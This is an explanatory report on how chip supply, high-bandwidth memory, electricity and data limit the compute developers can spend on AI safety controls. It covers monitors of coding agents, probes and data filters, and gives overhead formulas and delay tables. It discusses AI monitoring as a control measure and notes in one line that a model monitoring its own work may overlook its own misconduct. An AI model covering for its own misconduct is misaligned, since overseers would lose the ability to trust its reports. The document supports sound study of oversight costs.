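# How Chip Supply, Electricity and Data Limit AI Safety Controls

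## What safety controls consume

A safety control is any technique that prevents, detects or limits harmful behaviour by an AI system, in training, testing or use. Developers of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, filter dangerous material out of training data, train models to refuse certain requests, monitor what the models write for signs of misconduct, and test new models before release. This work largely uses the same resources as building and running the models: AI chips and their memory, electricity, data, and specialists' time. While a chip is running a monitor, it cannot run a model for customers or train the next one, so limits on chip supply also limit how much safety work a developer can do.

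Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, or in chips of a standard type, usually Nvidia's H100. Large counts are written in shorthand, where 2e29 means a 2 followed by 29 zeros.

### Training, reinforcement learning and inference

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights after every batch to improve later predictions. A common rule estimates the compute for this stage as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, used this rule in an August 2024 study. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. With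 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of the largest known datasets at the time, the rule gives 3.6e25 floating-point operations (FLOP), close to the 4e25 that Epoch AI reports for the model. Training used 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days and required 27 megawatts (MW) of installed power, or 1,700 watts per chip including cooling, networking and other equipment.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, a checking program or a second model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned reward. Developers scaled up pre-training by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4 and have since moved much of their effort to RL, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. RL needs far less human data than pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by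 Google DeepMind, cites an estimate that, for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1, tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers led to trillions of tokens of generated training data. RL replaces human text with compute, which is needed to generate and score all those attempts.

Inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, uses compute for every question, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains. The model first reads the input and then writes the answer, and these two stages have different needs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models them for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Suppose 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000 in return. By Epoch AI's formulas, which assume the chips' theoretical top speeds, reading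 the input takes about 100 milliseconds of calculation, while moving the weights from memory to the processors takes about 1 millisecond. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the rack must fetch all 500 gigabytes of weights again, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. Over 1,000 tokens, this fetching takes about 920 milliseconds, many times longer than the calculation.

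Processor speed limits how fast a model reads text, and memory speed limits how fast it writes. The memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sits in stacks beside the processor, and a manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins the two into one AI chip. The difference between reading and writing matters for safety controls because a monitor that reads a long record of an agent's work and writes a one-line verdict relies more on processor speed than the agent does.

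### The main kinds of control

The table lists the controls in common use or under development. Its third column is a judgement about typical practice, and most controls use more than one input.

| Control | How it works | Input it draws on most | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes dangerous material from training data | Data, since a filter also discards useful text | Once per dataset |
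| Alignment training | Trains a model towards intended behaviour, often through RL | Human judgements and examples | Once per model |
| Monitoring | A program or second model reads inputs, reasoning and actions and flags problems | Compute for inference | With every token covered |
| Activation classifier (probe) | A small detector reads the model's internal numerical state while it runs | Labelled examples | Mostly once per model |
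| Scalable oversight | Helps weaker supervisors judge the work of more capable models | Compute for inference | With every judgement |
| Interpretability | Researchers work out what a model's internal state represents | Compute and researchers' time | Once per model, and again with each investigation |
| Testing | Evaluators look for dangerous abilities and conduct | Expert time | With every model version |
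| Controls built into chips | Hardware reports or restricts its own use | Chip design and manufacturing | Once per chip generation |

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents uses both computing power and human labor. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a large model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the agents' reasoning and tool use and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. More chips would let the monitor read more sessions, but the reviewers' time would still limit how many suspicious cases they could check.

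### One-off and running costs

Some controls require the same amount of compute however much people use the model. For example, a data filter with 1 billion parameters uses about two FLOP per parameter to process each token, one for multiplication and one for addition. A single pass over 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 3e22 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Similarly, a probe needs labelled examples for training, but running it adds little compute because the model has already calculated the internal state that the probe reads.

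The compute needed for monitoring grows as a model is used more. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects inference over a model's lifetime to take about as much compute as its training. If a model of Llama's size followed that pattern, and a monitor added a fifth to the compute used for every token, the monitor would use 8e24 FLOP over the model's life, more than 250 times as much as the filter. The filter's size and the monitor's share are illustrative assumptions, but the monitor would still use more compute than the filter even if either assumption were far off.

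One-off work on a safety control has to be repeated for each new model, so frequent releases make it a regular demand. For example, a probe that works on one model may fail on its successor, whose internal state differs. The compute needed to run controls may also rise. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, working from OpenAI's benchmark data, found that a gain which takes 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning (RL) compute. He concludes that most future gains from RL will require models to write much longer reasoning. A monitor that reads all of that reasoning would have to process correspondingly more text.

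### The basic accounting

Suppose a developer has total compute C and does an amount U of useful work with it, meaning everything except the control: training, experiments and service to customers. The control covers a share m of that work. Its overhead h is the extra compute it needs, as a fraction of the compute of the work it covers. The control then uses mhU, and the two uses together exhaust the total:

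U + mhU = C, so U = C / (1 + mh)

If the control covers everything (m = 1) with an overhead of 20 per cent (h = 0.2), useful work falls to C/1.2, or 83 per cent of C. The developer loses 17 per cent of its compute rather than 20 because the overhead is a fraction of the useful work, not of total compute. Covering half the work leaves 91 per cent, and covering a tenth leaves 98. If a developer uses several controls, their mh terms add in the denominator, provided each overhead counts only against the original work.

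An overhead of this size is realistic. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI puts its own monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute it monitors. The company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total overhead, but Epoch AI's figures allow a rough guess at an upper range. In the allocations Epoch AI collected for *AI in 2030*, inference took 60 to 80 per cent of large developers' compute. At those shares, a monitor with h = 0.2 that covered all inference and no training would leave between 86 and 89 per cent of C for useful work.

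C has to include experiments as well as finished models. Published figures for "training compute" can mislead because they usually count only the final run. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 by that measure, but Epoch AI judges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* that GPT-5's development as a whole probably took more.

Total compute is also fixed only in the short run. Forecasts cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* imply that the capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic will grow about fourfold in 2026. At that pace, a developer's compute grows by a factor of 1.2 in about seven weeks. Full monitoring at h = 0.2 would therefore keep the developer's useful work about seven weeks behind where it would otherwise be, for as long as the growth continued. If capacity only doubled each year, the lag would be about three months,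 because the developer would take longer to add the same proportion of compute.

FLOP are an imperfect unit for measuring what safety controls consume. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its compute capacity grew 2.6 times. The same accounting works for memory bandwidth or electricity, and a developer should apply it to whichever input is scarcest.

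### Binding constraints

The binding constraint is the input that runs out first, so that more of any other does not help. A company with chips in a warehouse and no grid connection gains nothing from another shipment of chips. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats AI as the product of chips, data and electricity, and names electricity as the most binding of the three on the growth of American compute.

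In an August 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year to 2030. It compared four constraints by estimating the largest training run each would allow.

| Constraint | Estimate for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
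| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Minimum delay in processing each batch | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2e29 FLOP, 5,000 times the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. It expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower numerical precision to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or 6 GW. To estimate supply, Epoch AI projected 90 GW of American data-centre capacity and subtracted 60 GW for uses other than AI. It assumed that the largest developer would hold a third of the remainder and give 80 per cent of its share to one run. That came to 8 GW, a thin margin over the 6 GW needed.

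The same run would take almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips, and the bottlenecks in chip supply were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The estimates for data had the widest range, mainly because it is unclear how much images and video can add to text. Developers might fill a gap with synthetic data (text that a model generates for training), but Epoch AI estimated that this would roughly double the compute a training run needs, so a shortage of data can lead to a shortage of chips. Latency, the time that signals and calculations take to pass through the system, was the most distant limit. It matters because a training run must process its batches in sequence.

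Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second. It left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

Epoch AI has since revised parts of the forecast. *AI in 2030* puts the largest runs of that year at about 1e29 FLOP, half the earlier figure, yet expects them to need about 10 GW. It also cites reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months, and a shorter run needs more power for the same compute. These reports are hard to reconcile with a separate Epoch AI analysis, in which training times grow by a factor of 1.4 a year and reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. *AI in 2030* says public text could run out before 2027 but no longer expects this to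 stop growth, since RL generates its own training material. The 2024 estimate had left out synthetic data.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is more cautious about growth in compute. Larger projects need new data centres, then power plants, then chip factories, and each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning and use. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster that would arrive around 2030 at current growth rates would instead arrive around 2035.

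The available figures do not yet show growth in training compute slowing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run in a summary by Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. The 2024 forecast is 400 times larger, a level that training would reach in a little under four years at the current growth rate. But the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Training can outpace the supply of chips for a while, but only by taking a larger share from inference, experiments or safety controls.

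Epoch AI examined how far capabilities could grow, but the same limits affect safety controls differently. Shortages of power and chips reduce C, and so limit every control that involves running a model. Running out of public text matters less, because probes and alignment training need labelled examples of good and bad conduct, which the open web mostly does not supply. Latency is a distant limit on training but an everyday concern for a monitor that must clear an action before an agent takes it. Expert time is not one of the four constraints. A larger training run needs extra chips far more than extra people, whereas human review grows with the number of cases that monitors flag.

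## Chips and memory: what sets the total

A developer's total compute, C, depends first on how many AI chips the world's factories can make. Each chip needs logic dies to do the calculating, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Only a handful of companies supply these, and new factories take years to build.

### How manufacturers make an AI chip

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the leading AI chips but buy the components from others. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies on thin discs of silicon called wafers, which it then cuts into individual dies. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced capacity for making logic dies, and that it makes a die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

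SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only three companies that make HBM. They make it by stacking layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Micron stacks 12 to 16 layers, according to Sharma (2026) in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*. To connect the layers, the manufacturer etches vertical holes through the silicon, fills them with metal to carry signals, and adds tiny contacts to both faces of each layer (SemiAnalysis, *Scaling the Memory Wall*). A company can convert an existing DRAM line to HBM by adding equipment for these steps, but each bit of HBM uses up the capacity for about three bits of conventional memory (Sharma, 2026).

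In the last step, about eight weeks before shipment, TSMC sets the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. TSMC uses this process, which it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory. All the parts must be on hand by then, so a memory shortage holds up finished logic dies.

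### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in those months. Industry estimates put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, almost a fivefold increase in two years.

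As the packaging shortage eased, memory ran short. China had been a major buyer of HBM, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls closed most of that market. The four American designers soon bought the HBM that China no longer did, because they were making more chips and putting more memory in each. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes (GB) of HBM, about twice as much as the older H200. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were using nearly all the world's HBM.

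| Component | Makers | Share of 2025 supply used by the four designers | Share of component spending, early 2024 | Share of component spending, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic dies | Mostly TSMC | About 12% | 14% | 13% |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Over 90% (80–85% in another Epoch AI estimate) | 19% | 15% |

Logic dies have been easier to obtain because most of them go into phones, computers and networking equipment, and AI chip designers can outbid those customers. HBM and CoWoS have few other buyers, so more supply has to come from new capacity. Logic dies may become harder to obtain too, since Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to the newer 3-nanometre process and AI will take a larger share of the most advanced production.

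The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimated these figures from company revenues, typical prices and the known contents of each chip. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, Epoch AI puts memory's share of this spending at 48 to 56 per cent in early 2024 and 60 to 67 per cent in late 2025. The ranges would overlap only if the cost estimates for all the other components were also wrong, and in the opposite direction. Memory's share therefore almost certainly rose, though perhaps by less than the central estimates imply.

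Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines that go into them. This is better evidence of a shortage than memory's larger share of spending, which does not prove a shortage by itself because each chip now contains more memory.

The evidence that packaging has eased is fairly good but not conclusive. Capacity has grown, and the four designers no longer take all of it. But the analyst firm Futurum Group still names packaging alongside HBM as a constraint on AI chips, and four customers buy more than 80 per cent of the output, which leaves little slack. Most likely, packaging remains tight but memory now runs out first.

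### How long the memory shortage may last

SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, said in October 2026 that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). A year earlier, the company's forecast went only as far as 2027, when it expected HBM supply to remain tight (The Korea Times, 2025, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*).

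TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) points out that memory makers need to talk up future profits and reassure investors, which gives them an interest in forecasting scarcity. Contracts are stronger evidence than forecasts, and SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The forecast of scarcity in 2029 and 2030 rests on the company's view of demand and on how long it takes to build a factory.

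Construction times suggest that the shortage will be long. SK Hynix broke ground on its first American factory, in Indiana, in August 2026 and expects the state to be a key HBM production site by 2030, according to Eastmoney's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). Root.cz (2026) mentions a $13 billion SK Hynix plant that will not start operating until 2030. Once a factory is built, the manufacturer still has to increase production gradually, and the processes for advanced memory are becoming more difficult. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025, but much of that spending will not increase memory output for several years. Micron expects its new American plants to start sooner, from 2027.

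Converting DRAM lines is quicker than building a factory, but ordinary memory is also scarce. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold nearly all its DRAM and storage chips for 2026. The research firm TrendForce expected average DRAM prices to rise by 50 to 55 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

A fall in demand could end the shortage early. By late October 2026, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, largely because investors feared that AI spending would slow. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korean exports could be as much as $100 billion below earlier forecasts if large American technology companies cut back on infrastructure.

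### Why a separate monitor needs its own memory

A monitor that runs as a separate model needs memory for its own weights and for its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token it has read. Without the cache, the monitor would have to process the whole text again for each new token it writes.

A monitor with 100 billion parameters needs 100 GB for its weights at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter. We assume its cache needs as much memory per token as that of Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch AI's inference study. Kimi's cache takes about 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, so a transcript of 128,000 tokens, a typical length for a long agent session, needs about 4.5 GB. The table uses memory sizes from Sharma and from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

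| Nvidia chip | HBM | Left after loading the monitor | Long transcripts it can hold at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | Monitor does not fit | None |
| H200 | 141 GB | 41 GB | About 9 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 80 GB | About 18 |
| Rubin | Up to 288 GB | 188 GB | About 42 |

These are upper limits, since other software also needs some of the memory. A model that didn't compress its cache as Kimi does would fit fewer transcripts. On H100s, the developer would have to split the monitor across two chips or store its weights at 4 bits, which halves their size but makes them less precise.

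A monitor needs less memory bandwidth than an agent, but it occupies memory all the time, even when there are no transcripts to check. It is also inefficient when there are only a few, because the chip must read all the model's weights from memory for every token of the verdict, whether it is processing one transcript or 40 at once. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an extreme example of a model with 1.6 terabytes of weights running on 20 H100s. For each token, the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds, so the processors are busy for about 0.2 per cent of the time.

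Developers avoid this waste by handling many requests together. A monitor that reviews sessions afterwards can wait for a large batch, but one that must approve an action before the agent takes it cannot wait long. It will therefore often run smaller batches and use its memory less efficiently.

SemiAnalysis notes that the caches of long agent conversations also strain HBM capacity, so operators have to move some of them to DRAM or storage drives, which are slower. A separate monitor has to build its own cache for the same text, because the stored values depend on the weights of the model that computed them.

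The overhead in memory can therefore differ from the overhead in calculation. Suppose a developer runs one copy of the 100 GB monitor for every copy of Kimi K2.6, whose weights take 500 GB. The monitor then adds 20 per cent to the memory needed for weights, however little text it processes. If one monitor serves ten copies of the agent, it adds only 2 per cent. A second instance of the agent's own model could also do the monitoring. It would share the weights already in memory and need only another cache, but a model may overlook its own misconduct. An activation classifier needs almost no extra memory.

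### What a control costs in time

A developer whose compute is growing can make up for the work a control displaces by waiting for more chips. If its compute grows g-fold each year, a control of overhead h on all of its work sets it back by T years, the time its compute takes to grow by a factor of 1 + h:

g^T = 1 + h, so T = ln(1 + h) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the control covers only a share m of the work, mh replaces h.

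| Overhead (h) | Delay at g = 1.5 | Delay at g = 2.5 | Delay at g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 months | 0.6 months | 0.4 months |
| 20% | 5.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.6 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 5.3 months | 3.5 months |
| 100% | 20.5 months | 9.1 months | 6 months |

The middle column is closest to the current growth of world supply, which Epoch AI puts at about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. This figure describes new supply, while the formula needs the growth of all chips in operation. The two are close, since chips in operation grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* covers. Under an older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, a 20 per cent overhead would cause a delay of 1.8 months instead of 2.4.

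It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI found some signs of a slowdown but judged them statistically insignificant. They may reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter ending in July 2026. Shipments of Google's AI chips through its partner Broadcom doubled in the third quarter to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, so production can rise quickly despite the memory shortage.

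Supply grows through better chips and more spending. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. If supply grows 2.5-fold a year, the remaining factor of about 1.7 must come from higher spending. If spending stopped rising while chips kept improving at the same pace, growth would eventually fall to about 1.5-fold a year, and a control with a 20 per cent overhead would cause a delay of 5.4 months. The spending slump that investors fear would make memory easier to buy, but it would more than double the delay from the same control.

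The delay stays constant only if the growth rate and the overhead do. Even then, the control's share of compute amounts to more computation each year as C grows.

Both h and g should also refer to the scarcest input. Epoch AI estimates that the total speed of the memory shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0 to 4.5-fold a year, which is faster than computing power has grown. Memory is still scarce because demand has grown even faster. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed worldwide was growing about tenfold a year. If memory speed is the scarcest input and a control adds 20 per cent to the demand for it, the delay is about a month and a half.

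### How much compute developers could still buy

A single developer's computing power can grow faster than world supply if the developer takes a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, based on the power capacity of the company's data centres. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta owned more chips than any of these three, but they used many of them for cloud customers, advertising and recommendations, so the share available to their frontier AI teams is uncertain.

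By then chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI therefore had 10 to 15 per cent of the running total, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent, and the five largest developers probably had less than half. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. The estimates leave out the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers.

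Most of the world's AI chips therefore belong to, or are used by, someone else, and a developer that wants to add a control without cutting its other work could try to rent some of them. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, a control that added 20 per cent to all its computing would have required the equivalent of 340,000 more H100s. Anthropic made a deal of roughly that size in 2026, when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

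The chips that frontier developers do not use are mostly running other work, so a developer that wants them has to outbid their current users. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. New chips also need data centres with enough electricity.

This room to expand will shrink if the leading developers keep growing faster than the rest of the industry. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and keep growing at that faster rate reach 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five. If the world's total grows only 2.6-fold a year, as it did most recently, they would reach 80 per cent in a little over three years by the same calculation. After that, the leading developers could grow little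 faster than chip production. At the current pace of production, the delay from a 20 per cent overhead would then lengthen from 1.6 months to about 2.4.

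## Electricity and data-centre sites

A developer that has secured chips still needs a site that can power them, and in the United States getting power can take longer than getting chips.

### How power reaches the chips

Power stations feed a grid of high-voltage lines. Near the data centre, transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (heavy-duty circuit breakers) divides the supply among the buildings. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI chips draw about 40 per cent of a data centre's power. The rest goes to other server parts, network switches, cooling and losses. A site's size may therefore be given as IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or as facility power, which includes cooling and is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times higher.

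Grid connection is the step that most often delays American projects. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes it as the bottleneck that pushed AI companies towards generating their own power. Before anything large joins the grid, the operator must study how it will change power flows and whether the lines need upgrading. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centres that ask for more than 200 megawatts (MW) face similar waits, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. An insurance executive told Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, that companies typically want power within two years.

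A developer that cannot wait for a grid connection can generate power on site from natural gas, using turbines, large piston engines or fuel cells. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because the generators are on the customer's side of the meter. At many sites, developers plan to rely on it until the grid connection arrives, then keep the generators as backup. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, expect such plants to supply about 3 gigawatts (GW) of American data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. They count another 75 GW in binding equipment orders. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on this market and has an interest in its growth, but they also describe at length how orders fail to become power stations.

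An air permit can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Turbine makers have sold their output past 2030, and transformers and switchgear are scarce. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico has met several of these obstacles. In November 2025 the developer applied to build two gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of a pollutant a year, the threshold for the longest federal review. After more than 7,000 public comments, it withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, and in August 2026 the state's supreme court suspended the new permit proceedings. The gas pipeline was due that month but had no approved route. Holbrook and colleagues now expect the first gas in April or May 2027.

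### Grid queues and the Texas pause

Queues for grid connections exaggerate demand because developers often apply to several utilities for the same project. As of August 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had more than 1,800 projects in its queue, about 90 per cent of them data centres. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, developers had requested more than 474 GW for these projects, while the state's record demand is not much more than 90 GW. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it conditionally placed 204 projects in its top tier and excluded 373 from its first group study. The top tier still came to 66 GW, almost three-quarters of record demand.

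On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres in the queue. The same day, ERCOT paused the group study and approvals to switch on data centres of 75 MW or more. In September Abbott stopped the state from issuing environmental permits for data centres. Regulators resumed issuing them in mid-November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them on 17 December.

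A broader pause may follow. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium on data centres, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

### How large the sites are becoming

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle as the largest site in November, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 MW. Epoch AI infers many of these figures from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. About 80 per cent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two sites is uncertain.

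Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, more than any other site on Epoch AI's list. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's present size, it would be about 3,600 MW by then. The gap may be an early sign of slower growth, or the list may be missing larger planned sites because Epoch AI adds them only once construction has started.

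Training runs could outgrow any of these sites. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the American electricity industry's research institute and Epoch AI, projects that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. It divides the growth in training compute, which has been four- to fivefold a year, by annual gains in chip efficiency and run length, which both reduce the power needed. With mid-range values of 4.5-fold growth in compute, 40 per cent better efficiency and 15 per cent longer runs, power grows by 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8-fold a year, near the top of the projected range of 2.2 to 2.9. The low end continues the historical trend. Epoch AI cautions that the projection describes demand and does not establish that so much power can be supplied by 2030.

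### Whether developers can pay their way round the shortage

The Decoder's *Aging power grid puts OpenAI and Microsoft's growth at risk* reports a Financial Times analysis that new American data centres will need 44 GW by 2028 but get only about 25 GW. An insurance executive whom Osmonbekov interviewed expects 50 to 60 per cent of data-centre projects to miss their planned dates. Utilities generally do not connect customers they cannot serve reliably, so data centres will probably either open late or have connections that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. On this view, which CSIS shares, power is the binding constraint, and a developer with money and chips still has to wait for electricity.

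Epoch AI has disputed this since at least December 2025, when it published a newsletter titled *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*. Ostrovsky gives the main argument, which is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for chips can probably pay for power, even at a high price. Prices from Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis support him. Buildings and chip racks cost roughly $32 billion per GW of IT power, based on Epoch AI's figures for a hypothetical 10 GW cluster. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an on-site power plant costs about $5 billion per GW, which would add about a sixth to that. They calculate that 20 days of inference revenue would cover the cost of the plant, assuming the whole site sells model output at current prices. Even at a tenth of that revenue, it would take less than a year.

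Data centres could also make better use of the existing grid. Utilities build for peak demand, so much of their capacity is idle most of the time. Epoch AI cites a finding that the American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. Developers could also split a training run between sites. Epoch AI designed a 10 GW run across data centres near 23 existing gas plants, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of what the data centres would cost to build, and would lengthen training by at most 5 per cent. Epoch AI concluded that power is unlikely to slow AI much.

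Later events partly support this. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. By September 2026 OpenAI was about to open a Texas campus with 1.4 GW of IT power, all supplied by on-site gas engines. One buyer paid 16 per cent over the original price for someone else's place in a turbine maker's queue, or 46 per cent with all costs included. Such a purchase moves one developer forward without adding a turbine, but engine makers are expanding production. INNIO plans to increase its annual output from 3.5 GW in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

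Money has done less to speed up governments and courts. In Texas, Abbott wants data centres to pay for all the grid equipment they need, but paying for it does not end ERCOT's pause. It seems most likely that limits on power will not stop the industry's growth over several years but can still delay a developer at a particular site for a year or more. That developer has to treat its power supply as fixed when it decides how to run its safety controls.

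### Running monitors on older chips

If chips are scarce but electricity is not, a developer can run its monitors on older chips that it no longer wants for frontier work. This leaves 100 per cent of the new chips' capacity for useful work. If the new chips also had to run a monitor with a 20 per cent overhead, that share would fall to 83 per cent.

Running the monitor on older chips is less practical when power is short, because they use more energy for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 40 per cent a year, so a three-year-old chip uses 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as much energy per operation as a new one. If the monitor adds 20 per cent to compute and runs on three-year-old chips while the main work runs on new ones, it adds 0.2 × 2.7, or about 55 per cent, to power use. With a fixed power supply, useful work falls to 1/1.55, or about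 65 per cent, of what it would be without the monitor.

For a wider set of chips Epoch AI found a slower improvement of 26 per cent a year, which gives a lower overhead.

| Age of the monitor's chips | Overhead in power (40% a year) | Useful work left (40% a year) | Overhead in power (26% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 20% | 83% | 20% |
| 1 year | 28% | 78% | 25% |
| 2 years | 39% | 72% | 32% |
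| 3 years | 55% | 65% | 40% |
| 4 years | 77% | 57% | 50% |

Data on whole sites support the higher rate. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months. The record for power doubles every ten months, so compute per watt at the largest sites must be rising by about 43 per cent a year.

The table treats progress as smooth, although chips improve in jumps with each generation. It also assumes that the developer's other work runs on the newest chips, that old and new chips are equally busy, and that cooling and networking grow in step with the chips' own power. A monitor that fits in one server needs less networking than a frontier model, which would lower its overhead. The efficiency figures count calculations, so they are better suited to a monitor that mostly reads than to one that writes long explanations and depends on memory speed. Chips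 from 2023 may also have too little memory for a large monitor, as the H100 did in the previous section's example.

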